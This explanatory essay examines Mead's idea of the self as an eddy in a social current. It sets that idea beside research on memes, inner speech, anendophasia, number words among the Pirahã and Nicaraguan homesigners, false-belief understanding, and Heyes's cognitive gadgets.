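# Individual minds as eddies in a flow of shared memes, and what that means for the self

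## What does it mean to call a mind an eddy?

The American philosopher George Herbert Mead (1863–1931) called the self "an eddy in the social current and so still a part of the current". He held that people have no self before they deal with others. A child arrives in a family, a nation and a language, takes over the attitudes it finds there, and becomes a self by responding to them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Susan Blackmore later made similar claims about the whole mind, using the idea of memes, pieces of culture that people copy from one another. These positions share the "eddy view", that a mind or self is a persisting pattern in a flow of socially transmitted material and remains part of the flow that made it.

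Mead's sentence comes from *Mind Self and Society*, which his former student Charles Morris put together after Mead died in 1931. The book came out in 1934. According to Carreira da Silva and Brito Vieira's *A Classic with no Author*, Morris started from a stenographer's transcript of Mead's social psychology lectures of winter 1928 (Morris's preface says 1927). He took more than a fifth of the volume from a student's notes on the 1930 course, and he turned Mead's typically short sentences into long ones. The word "eddy" may therefore not be Mead's own. The idea is more likely to be his, because the whole lecture argues that the self is "not so much a substance as a process", a conversation with others that a living body has taken inside itself.

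### What a physical eddy is like

The lecture does not spell the comparison out, and it is worth checking against real eddies, which hydrologists have measured in some detail.

An eddy forms when a current runs past a log, a boulder or a bend in the bank. The fast water separates from the edge, and the water in the sheltered pocket begins to circle. *Defining and measuring the mean residence time of lateral surface transient storage* (Jackson, Haggerty and colleagues, 2012) describes a study of 22 such pockets in four small streams in Oregon. The researchers pumped in salt water until the concentration held steady, then switched off the pump and timed how fast the salt washed out. By their simplest measure, the volume of the pocket divided by the flow through it, water stayed for an average of 27 seconds at the quickest site and just under ten minutes at the slowest. At one site on Oak Creek,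 where the average was 97 seconds, they ran three trials roughly twenty minutes apart. That was enough time for the eddy to change its water about a dozen times between trials, yet it was still the same eddy. Some water changed more slowly, and salt in the small, slow swirls at the sides was still there when the next trial began.

An ocean eddy can last for months while the water in it is replaced. In *Persistence and material coherence of a mesoscale ocean eddy*, Denes, Froyland and Keating (2021) followed a simulated eddy in the South Atlantic for 350 days. They estimated that half the water in it on day 200 had entered within the previous 68 days, and that half would leave within the next 79. They also looked for a core of water that stayed in the eddy and found none. Water near the centre had the shortest stay, with a median that never exceeded 60 days.

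Some ocean eddies keep a core of their own water for as long as they last, so the claim that an eddy has "no material of its own" is true of many eddies but not all. Someone who believes in an inner self that owes nothing to society can therefore accept Mead's comparison and liken the self to an eddy with a core.

An eddy is real, but its edge depends partly on what the person drawing it wants to know. *Defining Coherent Vortices Objectively from the Vorticity* (2015) notes that fluid mechanics still has no universal definition of a coherent vortex, and favours drawing the edge along a surface that the fluid does not cross. That would give some vortices a clear boundary. But researchers usually identify ocean eddies by their spin or by the height of the sea surface, and water crosses the boundaries these methods give. When Denes and colleagues tried three different outlines for their eddy,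 the time that water spent inside it depended on the outline.

Finally, an eddy changes the current. Stream eddies hold back some of what is dissolved in the water and release it later, so a pulse of salt or pollution spreads out as it travels downstream. *A detached eddy simulation model for the study of lateral separation zones* (Alvarez, Schmeeckle and Grams, 2017) models eddies in the Colorado River that continuously take in and release water, and the way their return flow meets the main current keeps changing. Mead similarly thought that, although no individual can reorganise a whole society, each one keeps altering it a little by replying to it.

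The comparison fails in at least two ways. First, water that leaves an eddy is gone, but a person who teaches a friend a song still knows it, because memes spread by being copied. Second, an eddy remains the same eddy when all its water is replaced, since one bucket of river water is much like another. But the memes that enter a mind make up much of its pattern, so it is far from obvious that someone would be the same person if all their language, skills and convictions were replaced.

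Mead's eddy is easily confused with the more famous whirlpool of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. "We are but whirlpools in a river of ever-flowing water," Wiener (1950) wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His river is the food and air that become flesh and bone and then leave the body, while the body keeps its pattern steady by regulating its temperature, oxygen, salt and so on. Wiener argued that one could in principle send a man by telegraph, since the pattern is what matters.

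Wiener's whirlpool argument does not involve other people. Someone who had never met another person would still be a whirlpool in Wiener's sense for as long as they ate and breathed, but on Mead's account they would have no self. When Wiener discusses minds, he places a mind's individuality in the memories it has kept and in its further development along lines already laid down, which is closer to a theory of what makes minds separate than of what they share.

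### Memes, organisms, minds, selves and persons

Mead described the contents of the social current as attitudes and gestures. The zoologist Richard Dawkins later introduced the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), defining it as "a unit of cultural transmission, or a unit of imitation". His examples include tunes, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots. A meme spreads from brain to brain by imitation in a broad sense, which includes hearing a lecture or reading an article. Dawkins's larger aim was to show that genes are only one kind of replicator. A replicator is anything that is copied with variation, where some variants are copied more than others because of their own features.

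He gave the example of "Auld Lang Syne". The copy in his head would last until he died and the copy in his songbook not much longer, but he expected copies of the tune to survive for centuries. This reverses Mead's picture, because the tune is now the form that lasts, and the singers pass through it as water passes through an eddy.

Dawkins also asked what two biologists share when both accept Darwin's theory but each understands it in their own way. He answered that the meme is whatever all such biologists have in common, so anything peculiar to one biologist's version is not part of it. He had doubts about how faithfully people copy memes and about where one meme ends and the next begins, and critics have emphasized both problems. Blackmore (1997), in *The Power of the Meme Meme*, counted anything a person learns by imitation as a meme, including every word in their vocabulary, but excluded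 anything learned by trial and error. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, points out that most people now associate the word "meme" with pictures on the internet. The eddy view uses the older, much wider sense.

Four more words need definitions, because writers on this subject tend to use them interchangeably. An organism is a living body. A mind is what an organism perceives, remembers, reasons and decides with. A self is what someone refers to as "I", together with their idea of what that is. A person is someone who can hold rights, make promises and answer for what they do.

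Wiener compares an organism to a whirlpool, Mead compares a self to an eddy, and Dennett's version, as Blackmore reports it, is about persons, whom he regards as apes infested with memes. Treating organisms, selves and persons as interchangeable can have consequences. Mead thought that dogs and horses have no selves because they have no language, and concluded that killing an animal does it no wrong. Going from "not a self" to "not something with rights" needs its own argument, because an animal with no idea of itself can still be hurt.

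### Five claims

"The mind is an eddy" sounds like one thesis. It is at least five, and they need different kinds of evidence.

- The origin claim: most of the contents and tools of a person's thought were acquired from other people.
- The unit claim: what people acquire comes as memes, units that spread according to how well they get themselves copied.
- The construction claim: culture builds the mind's abilities and its sense of self, and does not merely fill a mind that is already complete.
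- The boundary claim: a mind has no fixed edge at the skull or skin, and may be partly located in other people, tools and institutions.
- The self claim: there is no self over and above the pattern that the transmitted material forms in one body.

A woman who learned long division at school got every step from her teacher, and she now does the sums alone in her head. The origin claim is true of her long division, but nothing follows from it about where her mind ends. Conversely, a shepherd might work out by himself how to count sheep by cutting notches in a stick, and lose count without it. If tools can ever be parts of minds, the stick is a good candidate, even though he learned the method from no one.

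The origin claim can be true even if the unit claim is false. A boy who grows up with his grandmother's accent got it from her, but over thousands of conversations, and it is hard to say what the unit was. The construction claim is also separate. A cook may owe all two hundred of her recipes to other people and still have brought her own memory and sense of taste to the job. In that case culture supplied what she learned but did not build the mind that learned it. Learning to read might be different if it changes what a person can do with language, but experiments would have to show whether it does.

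The claim about the self is the one people most often confuse with the others. Blackmore holds that a self is a group of memes that thrive together, one of many such groups in the same brain. She argues in part that "there is no one in there", since a brain contains neurons and no little person controlling them. But this argument would be just as good if no human had ever imitated another. It counts against a controller in the head but doesn't show that what remains consists of memes.

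The five claims are not completely independent. If babies turn out to have some sense of self before they have learned anything from anyone, that would count against the self claim and require narrowing the construction claim. Still, it is possible to accept some of the claims without the others, as the main writers do. Mead held the construction and self claims but had no theory of competing units. His lecture is ambiguous on the boundary claim. He describes the self as "still a part of the current", but he also says the organisation of social life has been "imported into the organism", which suggests that it is now inside the individual.

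### Half past seven

Suppose a woman on a stalled train thinks, "I promised to be there by half past seven." This ordinary thought is hers, but how much of it came from other people?

The clock time came from other people, who divided the day into hours and the hours into sixty minutes, and got the clocks in one town to agree. The numeral and the phrasing came from them too. A German on the same train would think of half past seven as *halb acht*, "half eight", counting towards the coming hour instead of on from the last one. She also had to learn how promising works. Saying certain words can bind you to do something later, and you cannot release yourself, though the person you promised can. A gifted enough hermit might invent numerals, but it is harder to see how he could invent promising with nobody to make a promise to.

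Other parts plausibly don't come from teaching. She is worried, and she would feel time passing even without a watch. She also has a body, so she can't be anywhere else until the train has covered the remaining four miles.

Even in this small case, the sorting is not clean. A dog on the same train could be uneasy, but not about half past seven. The woman's worry is an unlearned feeling about something learned, and you cannot recover the plain feeling by taking away the idea of clock time. The word "I" is hard to sort for a different reason. She learned it from other people, but the self claim is about whether there was already something for it to refer to. If she had forgotten the time and looked it up on her phone, someone who accepts the boundary claim might say the phone was doing part of her remembering.

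Her memory of making this promise to this friend on the telephone last Tuesday fits neither group. People share the practice of promising and the biology of worry, but this memory comes from an event in her own life. She did not copy it from anyone, and she was not born with it.

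## How does talk with others become private thought?

The woman on the stalled train silently reminded herself of her promise. Mead and the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky both thought that silent talk like hers starts out as talk with other people. A child takes part in exchanges with adults and later learns to carry on both sides alone. Psychologists call this internalisation. If Mead and Vygotsky were right, the woman learned from others both her words and how to talk something over with herself.

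### Mead's ball player and taxpayer

Mead's account begins with two dogs squaring up for a fight. One dog circles, the other shifts its stance, and the first changes direction in response. Mead called these movements gestures, meaning the early part of an act that another animal reacts to. The dogs affect each other, but neither knows what its own movement means to the other. In *Thought, Communication, and the Significant Symbol*, a section of *Mind Self and Society*, Mead says that for a dog to know this, its gesture would have to call out the same response in itself as in the other dog.

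Talk with others can become private thought because speakers hear themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* quotes Mead's example of asking someone to bring a visitor a chair. The words arouse a tendency to fetch the chair in both the listener and the speaker, who will fetch it if the listener is slow. Mead called a gesture that affects both people this way a significant symbol. He was unsure whether it had to be vocal. In his 1922 article *A Behavioristic Account of the Significant Symbol*, he allowed that gestures people can see or feel themselves making have some of the same effect. Deaf people who use a sign language do sign to themselves.

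Once people respond to their own words, they can use that response to control what they do. An animal that smells danger and bolts will start the rest of the herd running, but it isn't warning them. In *Mind as the Individual Importation of the Social Process*, Mead describes a man who calls "fire" and feels something of the terror that the call arouses in others, so he can stop himself from calling. Mead calls this "taking the attitude of the other", the central step in his account.

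People also learn to take the attitude of a whole group. When you meet a stranger on the pavement, you know nothing about him in particular, but you know what anyone would do, so you step to the other side. In *The "I" and the "Me" as Phases of the Self*, Mead calls this stranger the "generalized other".

Mead (1934), in *The "I" and the "me"*, uses a ball game to explain the last two steps. A player with the ball knows what his teammates want from him and what will follow if he throws it to one of them. These expectations, organised in his own head, are the "me". His throw is the "I", the response he makes to them. Neither he nor anyone else knows exactly what it will be until he has made it: "Perhaps he will make a brilliant play or an error." By the time he can look back at the throw it is a memory, and has become part of the "me" that he responds to next. (Mead thought that without this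 uncertainty there would be nothing new in experience and no conscious responsibility.)

The ball player's team is on the field with him, but in *Social Attitudes and the Physical World*, the section with the sentence about the eddy, Mead describes a man who does the same thing alone. The man considers a tax illegitimate. Before he meets the assessor, he imagines himself as the assessor, makes the demand of himself, and answers it. Mead says that this answer is what an idea is. He contrasts the taxpayer with a man who is threatened and knocks the other person down at once, without having had an idea. If that man instead counts to ten and considers what the threat means, he is thinking.

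It matters for the eddy view that, in Mead's account, other people's attitudes make up only the "me". The "I" is a living body's reply to them, so a self contains something that nobody passed on. It also matters that Mead did not think the process was imitation. He denied that there is any general faculty of copying, and pointed out in *The Vocal Gesture and the Significant Symbol* that it takes quite a while to get one bird to reproduce another's song. The ball player's teammates want to catch the ball, and he learns from that to throw it. This is hard to describe as copying a meme, since his action differs from theirs.

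Mead also drew a much stronger conclusion, that there could be no thought without language, because he knew of no other way a mind could arise. But not knowing of another way is weak evidence that there isn't one, and the conclusion is partly true by definition, since "mind" was Mead's word for this inner conversation. Some people can still reason after losing most of their language to a stroke, which is direct evidence against his conclusion.

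### Vygotsky's three stages, and Bakhtin on borrowed words

Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speech* came out in 1934, the same year as Mead's lectures. His general principle was that each higher mental function appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child. He gave pointing as an example. A baby reaches for a toy and cannot get it. The mother takes the outstretched hand as a request, though the baby does not yet mean it as one, and brings the toy. After this has happened many times, the baby starts reaching as a signal to her, and the failed grab has become a gesture.

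On this account, speech goes through three stages. Suppose a father helps his daughter with a jigsaw and keeps asking where the edge pieces go. Later she does a jigsaw alone and asks herself the question out loud, which psychologists call private speech. Later still she asks it silently, which is inner speech. According to *Inner Speech* (Fernyhough, 2026), the talk can keep the to-and-fro of a conversation as it becomes internal, but it also gets shorter. The train passenger's sentence about her promise, for example, might shrink to the single word "late". Some inner speech also loses its tone and accent. At any age, inner speech can be spoken aloud again, as when an adult starts muttering over a tax form.

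The literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, also writing in Russia in the 1930s, argued that people learn words by hearing others use them to flatter, sell, mock or give orders, and that the words keep a trace of that use. For Bakhtin, a word is half someone else's until the speaker has adapted it to their own purpose, and some words are hard to adapt. A man who tells his son "because I said so" may be reminded of his own father saying it.

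Bakhtin's view complicates Mead's. The ball player's teammates all want roughly the same thing, so their attitudes combine easily into one "me". If Bakhtin was right, what people take in from others fits together less easily, and someone arguing with themselves may be using the words of two people who never agreed.

### Does the child need a self to begin with?

Charles Morris, who later edited Mead's lectures, asked in 1927 how one takes the role of another. Mead used role-taking to explain significant symbols, but he also seemed to need significant symbols to explain role-taking. The philosopher Dieter Henrich is associated with a more general form of this worry. Many theories explain self-awareness as turning one's attention inward and finding oneself. Henrich objected that I could not recognise what I found as me unless I already knew something about myself. For example, people often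 fail to recognise their own voice on a recording, and listening harder won't help unless they can connect that voice with themselves.

Mead's theory that a child gets a self by taking its mother's attitude towards it seems circular. To take her attitude, the child apparently must know that the attitude is hers and that she has it towards *this* child. It must then already be able to tell itself from other people, which looks like what Mead set out to explain.

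The best reply is that this first step requires very little. A kitten soon learns, without any idea of itself, that biting its own tail hurts and biting its brother's does not. Distinguishing your body from others in how you act is a separate ability from thinking of yourself as one person among others. Mead only has to assume the first ability at the start. He says that young children adjust to what comes to them "without there being present in their experience a self". Vygotsky's pointing example shows how the second could develop. The baby can take part in the exchange without understanding it, because the mother understands it and treats the baby's reach as a request before the baby can make one.

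The reply removes the circularity but narrows the claim. Mead can now explain how someone comes to think about themselves, but he must leave open whether the child's experience already had a first-person feel, which some philosophers call the minimal self.

It also doesn't explain why a child who frightens itself by screaming would take the fear to be someone else's response, rather than just feeling frightened. Mead's chair example suggests an answer. The speaker feels an inclination to get up, but the other person gets up. After enough cases like this, a child might learn that the same words produce one response in itself and another in somebody else. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how children learn, and Mead's case rests on everyday examples.

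### Children who talk to themselves

Vygotsky's version is easier to test, because its middle stage can be heard. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had reported in the 1920s that between 40 and 70 per cent of what five- and six-year-olds said in spontaneous conversation was "egocentric", meaning that the children took no account of a listener. The share fell sharply as they got older. Piaget took this talk for a sign of immaturity that children outgrow, but Vygotsky thought it became silent and turned into thought.

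Both men expected children to talk aloud to themselves less with age, so the decline doesn't show which of them was right. Changing the difficulty of a task is a better test. If a child talks aloud only because she forgets that listeners need to follow her, a harder puzzle shouldn't change how much she talks. If she talks to guide herself, she should talk more on a harder puzzle because she needs more guidance.

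*Task difficulty and private speech in typically developing and at-risk preschool children* describes a study of three- and four-year-olds, 52 developing typically and 25 with attention or language difficulties. The children built Duplo models and sorted cards, each at an easier and a harder level. Both groups talked more at the harder level. Their private speech also became less internalised, and more of it was about what to do next or how they were doing. The children with difficulties used less internalised speech overall, but they responded to harder tasks in much the same way.

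Forty-six five- and six-year-olds worked through Tower of London puzzles, in which the player rearranges coloured balls on pegs to match a pattern, and they talked most on the moderately difficult ones. That fits Vygotsky's theory, since a child has little use for guidance on an easy puzzle and may give up on an impossible one. But the theory also predicts a shift towards the kinds of talk that psychologists class as self-regulating, and the children showed no such shift.

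So children do seem to talk to themselves when a task is hard. It is less clear how much this helps, because a child who is stuck may talk out of frustration. No one could observe these children's silent thoughts, so the last stage, from private to inner speech, is inferred from what they stopped saying aloud.

### How often do adults talk to themselves?

Adults can report on their own silent speech, though not very reliably. *A thought I can talk to*, a 2026 paper on one gifted teenager's inner dialogue, puts the share of adults who report some quality of dialogue in their thinking at about 75 per cent. Figures like this depend on people's general impressions of their own minds.

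The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades on an alternative, Descriptive Experience Sampling. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) describes the method. Volunteers carry a beeper that goes off at random about six times a day, and they note what was in their experience just before each beep. Researchers interview them about each moment within 24 hours. They repeat this, typically on three to eight further days, because people are bad at it at first. In a typical first interview, a volunteer says she was "saying to myself" something, but after a few questions about the words and the voice, she no longer knows whether she was saying anything.

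Heavey and Hurlburt had earlier used this method with 30 students and found inner speech in only about a quarter of the sampled moments, with large differences between individuals. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches and found that questionnaires gave frequencies two to four times as high as the beeper did. The beeper method depends on skilled interviewers, who could in principle talk people out of reporting real inner speech. But volunteers who have to describe one particular moment are less likely to rely on their assumptions about what thinking is like.

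The examples in the 2013 paper also bear on Mead. Brian is silently saying "I don't want to go" while he works out what to tell a friend who is about to ring, which is what the taxpayer does. Angela has just noticed a restaurant and is saying "Thai food!" to herself, and Christine is looking at her foot and thinking that her little toe is ugly. It is hard to see whose demand Angela is answering. Inner speech can be a way to rehearse dealing with other people, but a good deal of it seems to be commentary on what the person notices.

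Researchers may soon be able to check for inner speech without relying on people's reports. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) describes a participant, T12, who memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody told T12 to use words. Activity in a speech-related part of the motor cortex let the researchers identify the arrow in each of the three positions at better than chance, probably because T12 was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". The evidence comes from one person doing one kind of task, the kind in which words are most obviously useful.

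### People who report little or no inner voice

If thinking is internalised talk, people with no inner talk should have serious difficulty thinking. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) looked for such people among 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire about their inner experience. They recruited 47 who scored high on inner speech and 46 who scored low, and gave both groups four tasks. In the first, participants saw five words one at a time and typed them back in order. In the second, they saw two pictures and judged whether the names of the pictured objects rhymed. In the third, they alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3, sometimes without a cue showing which came next. In the fourth, they judged whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

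| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in the right position, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Similar-sounding words recalled in the right position, out of 5 | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling (sock, clock), correct | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling (drawer, door), correct | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Adding and subtracting in turn without a cue, correct | 94.6% | 93.2% |
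| Silhouettes, correct | 95.6% | 95.5% |

People with less inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes. The small differences on the other two tasks were not statistically significant. The researchers had expected inner speech to make it harder to tell two cats apart than a cat and a dog, because both cats are called "cat". Both groups were slower with two cats or two dogs, but to the same degree.

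Among participants who said they had talked out loud during the tasks, the gap in word memory and rhyming disappeared. This suggests that using speech helps whether or not anyone can hear it, roughly as Vygotsky would have predicted. But only 23 people talked aloud during the memory task, and Nedergaard and Lupyan urge caution about results of this type because the study had little power to detect them. They also had not preregistered this analysis.

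People with less inner speech evidently had other ways to keep track of the sums. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped with their index finger for one type of task and their middle finger for the other. A tap can remind someone to subtract just as the word "subtract" can, so the finding counts against the idea that thought requires inner words. It doesn't count against the claim that private thought originates in talk with others, because the participants still learned subtraction from somebody.

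Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the word "anendophasia" for having no inner speech, but researchers still dispute whether anyone lacks it entirely. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepted the differences between the groups as an original contribution, but found no compelling evidence that some people have no inner speech at all. The low group was roughly the bottom fifth on a questionnaire, and a low score doesn't show that someone has no inner speech. Hurlburt replied to both sides in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026). He argued that anendophasia is an experience, or the lack of one, and not a theoretical construct, so researchers should first describe people's experience faithfully. Fernyhough thinks that some people likely have no inner speech, but that current methods probably can't identify them.

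Someone may also use inner language without hearing it. In *Resistance to Articulatory Interference in Auditory Verbal Aphantasia*, Pesci, Chauvin and colleagues gave rhyming tasks to 53 people, ten of whom reported hearing no inner voice. Participants judged rhymes once while a second task occupied their speech movements and once while they tapped a foot. Occupying speech movements reduced accuracy more in people with an ordinary inner voice than in people with a faint one or none. The researchers suggest that people with a faint or absent inner voice still have the sounds of words available in an abstract form and do not need to prepare to say them. Ten people is very few, and a larger replication is under way.

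A follower of Vygotsky could welcome this result, because Vygotsky expected inner speech to lose its outward features as it developed. On that reading, people who report silence may have internalised talk more thoroughly than others. But if any thought without words can count as very condensed speech, no report of wordless thinking could count against the theory. Pesci and colleagues avoid this problem by using rhymes, which nobody can judge without some grasp of how words sound. For thoughts unrelated to the sounds of words, we would need some comparable sign that language was involved.

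The 2024 study offers only a hint about Mead's own subject, how people deal with one another. The clearest differences on its final questionnaire concerned conversations. People with less inner speech said they were much less likely to practise a conversation beforehand, as the taxpayer does before he meets the assessor, or to go back over one afterwards. Nedergaard and Lupyan did not test whether these people are any worse at guessing what the other person will say.

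## How much of a person's thinking comes from other people?

Even people who do sums with little inner speech learned subtraction from somebody. According to the origin claim, most of a person's thinking comes from other people in this way. Subtraction clearly does and seeing in colour clearly doesn't, but other abilities are harder to classify, such as telling eight things from nine or realising that a friend is mistaken. Hardly anyone remembers learning these. One way to find out whether people learn them from others is to study people who missed the usual chances to do so.

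### Eight spools of thread

The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, seem to have no number words. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested this with spools of thread in *Number as a cognitive technology*. They put down one spool, added more up to ten, and asked six adults each time how many there were. All six called a single spool *hói*, which suggested the word meant "one". But in four other sessions, the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, and people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word seems to mean something like "few".

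Fourteen people, most of the adults in one village, then tried matching tasks. An experimenter set out four to ten spools, and the participant had to put down the same number of balloons.

| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even line, facing the participant | 54 of 56 |
| In a line broken into irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
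| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã did surprisingly well on the easiest task. Peter Gordon, who had tested them a few years earlier, saw mistakes even there, which suggested that people without number words might have no idea of an exact quantity. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon saw mistakes because the batteries he used as objects rolled about on an uneven surface. In their own test, people knew that seven balloons did not match eight spools, as long as they could pair them off. They had trouble when they had to keep track of a quantity across space or time. Their answers then varied by 15 to 20 per cent around the right number, so with eight hidden spools they were typically off by one or two.

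In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found that English speakers, who have number words, made the same matching mistakes as the Pirahã when the researchers stopped them from counting. Number words therefore seem to be a way of storing an exact quantity until you need it.

Some specialists were unconvinced. According to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*, Stanislas Dehaene expressed disbelief and Elizabeth Spelke pointed to possible biases in the experiment. A more obvious difficulty is that the Pirahã differ from English speakers in far more than vocabulary, and they may be bad at remembering exact numbers because they so rarely need to.

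Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, got round this by working in Nicaragua, where everybody uses exact numbers. They tested four deaf adults in their twenties who had never learned a spoken or a signed language. Such people invent gestures, known as homesign, to communicate with their hearing relatives. The four had jobs and friends. They could recognise notes and coins and judge which were worth more.

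When they saw cards with one, two or three items, they always held up the right number of fingers. With more than three items, they held up exactly the right number 44 per cent of the time, though they were usually close. One of them, retelling a cartoon about ten sheep in a pen, held up nine fingers. On matching tasks like the Pirahã ones, they scored 93 per cent for sets of up to three and 33 per cent for larger sets. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91 per cent on the larger sets, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 per cent, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the gap.

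The homesigners did know that a set has an exact size, but they had no reliable way of finding it. In one task the experimenter put objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then took one object out, doubled the contents, or only stirred them. The homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97 per cent of the trials where the number stayed the same and on none where it changed.

This is about as direct as evidence for the origin claim gets. Four intelligent adults had fingers, money and a number-using society around them, and none of them invented counting. But four is a small sample, and other evidence suggests that people can keep track of exact quantities without number words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* cites a study of Aboriginal Australian children whose languages have no words for large exact numbers. They did as well as English-speaking children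 from Melbourne by using the spatial layout of the objects. The paper also cites contrary evidence from the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who match sets exactly only up to about the number they can count to.

Reports that a language lacks number words also need checking. Earlier researchers had credited Awetý, another Amazonian language, with five or ten number terms, but in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026) found a shared counting system that goes up to twenty. Languages with few number words can also gain more. *Making up numbers in Pano languages* describes people in several Amazonian groups borrowing Spanish numerals and coining their own as economic pressure grows. Somebody has to invent each number word, but almost everyone who counts learned the words from other people.

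### Knowing that someone else is wrong

We obviously learn to count from others, but understanding that people can have false beliefs seems more like something we would pick up just by being around them.

The standard test of what psychologists call theory of mind, or mindreading, is a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room. His mother then moves it, and children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. To answer correctly, a child has to separate what Maxi thinks from what the child knows. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (Begby, 2023) reports the original results from 1983. No children aged three to four passed reliably, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six did, as did 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

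Nicaragua provides another natural experiment. It had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s. When authorities began sending them to a school in Managua, the staff tried and failed to teach them lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish. The children made up their own sign language in the playground. The first arrivals had few signs for thinking or knowing. Later arrivals learned the language from them, and it grew richer.

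Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, gave signers of both generations a version of the Maxi test that used very little language. Scientific American described a series of pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few mental-state signs and failed the test, despite some 25 years of dealing with other people. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed in that time also got better at understanding false beliefs. That improvement is hard to explain by a fixed difference between the generations.

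In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) compared four homesigners, who had no shared language, with six signers from the first generation and eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling. To avoid telling a story, they let participants make the mistake themselves. Each participant picked a plate with four cookies over a plate with two, then discovered that the four were fakes. A newcomer then came in, and the participant earned money for predicting which plate the newcomer would pick. A second version used a matchbox that contained a key.

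No homesigner predicted the newcomer's mistake in either version. With the cookies, three of the six signers and four of the eight Spanish speakers did. With the matchbox, one signer and three Spanish speakers did. The homesigners always bet that the newcomer would choose like someone who knew the truth, so they were not guessing.

Taken alone, this study would be weak evidence. If you dealt out the four correct cookie predictions at random among the four homesigners and eight Spanish speakers, the homesigners would get none about one time in seven. The Spanish speakers' results are also puzzling, because they had a full language from birth and half of them still failed at something most seven-year-olds can do. Either language is not enough, or the test partly measures a knack for odd games with researchers that people acquire at school. The study is more persuasive because Pyers and Senghas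 found much the same thing with different people and a different task.

The homesigners could all report what someone across the table was looking at, and they did as well as the other groups on a task about a photograph that had gone out of date. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reported that 34 of 35 people passed the photograph task and far fewer passed the false belief task. An out-of-date photograph is a lot like an out-of-date belief, so the difficulty seems specific to beliefs.

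Begby thinks the tests are misleading. Homesigners make sure they have someone's attention before they gesture, and they repeat or change a gesture when the other person looks lost. This seems to require some grasp of what other people know, and Begby warns that calling homesigners socially impaired is stigmatising. That is a fair objection to the word "impaired", but most of these examples involve noticing that someone lacks information, which may be easier than working out what they wrongly believe. de Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, point out that quite young children keep track of what others have seen but don't seem to attend to other people's mistakes.

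Language may also help children understand mistaken beliefs because a true sentence can contain a false claim. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam has never baked anything. Describing a false belief requires this structure, which is very hard to show in a picture. Three-year-olds find such sentences difficult. If a woman says she has found her slipper, but it is really a mouse, they will report that she said she found a mouse. De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children aged three to five for several months. By the last round of tests, understanding these sentences made the largest direct contribution to false-belief reasoning, while vocabulary and self-control had contributed indirectly. Children learning Cantonese, which barely marks embedded clauses, seem to learn to reason about false beliefs without them, so this grammar is probably one route among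 several.

### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

On the evidence so far, people learn exact numbers from others, and probably some of what they know about minds. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks they learn much more this way. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), she argues that imitation, mindreading and language are all "cognitive gadgets", abilities that children build by general-purpose learning from the people around them. Everyone agrees that culture supplies many of people's beliefs and techniques, but Heyes says it also supplies the mental abilities that process them.

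Her main example is reading. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for genes to have evolved specially for it, yet practised readers have specialised brain mechanisms for turning marks into speech. Teaching must have built them, so culture can produce new mental mechanisms. It is an open question how many of the others it produced.

Heyes thinks genes have made humans friendlier than their ape ancestors, more interested in one another, and better at learning and self-control generally. Newborns already turn their heads further to follow a face-like triangle of dark blobs than the same triangle upside down. But she denies that evolution has given babies anything as specific as an instinct for reading minds.

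Heyes's account of imitation shows how a gadget might get built. A baby can see her father's smile and feel her own, but she can't see her own, so she has to learn that the two match. Heyes argues that she learns this because adults constantly imitate babies. The baby smiles, her father smiles back, and after enough repetitions she connects the feeling with the sight. If so, newborns should not be able to imitate faces. Meltzoff and Moore reported in 1977 that they could, based on a famous experiment in which adults stuck out their tongues. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) then tested 106 infants repeatedly over their first nine weeks, and found them no more likely to stick out their tongues at someone doing the same than at someone doing something else. Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and said that it did show tongue imitation. The larger study favours Heyes, but the dispute continues.

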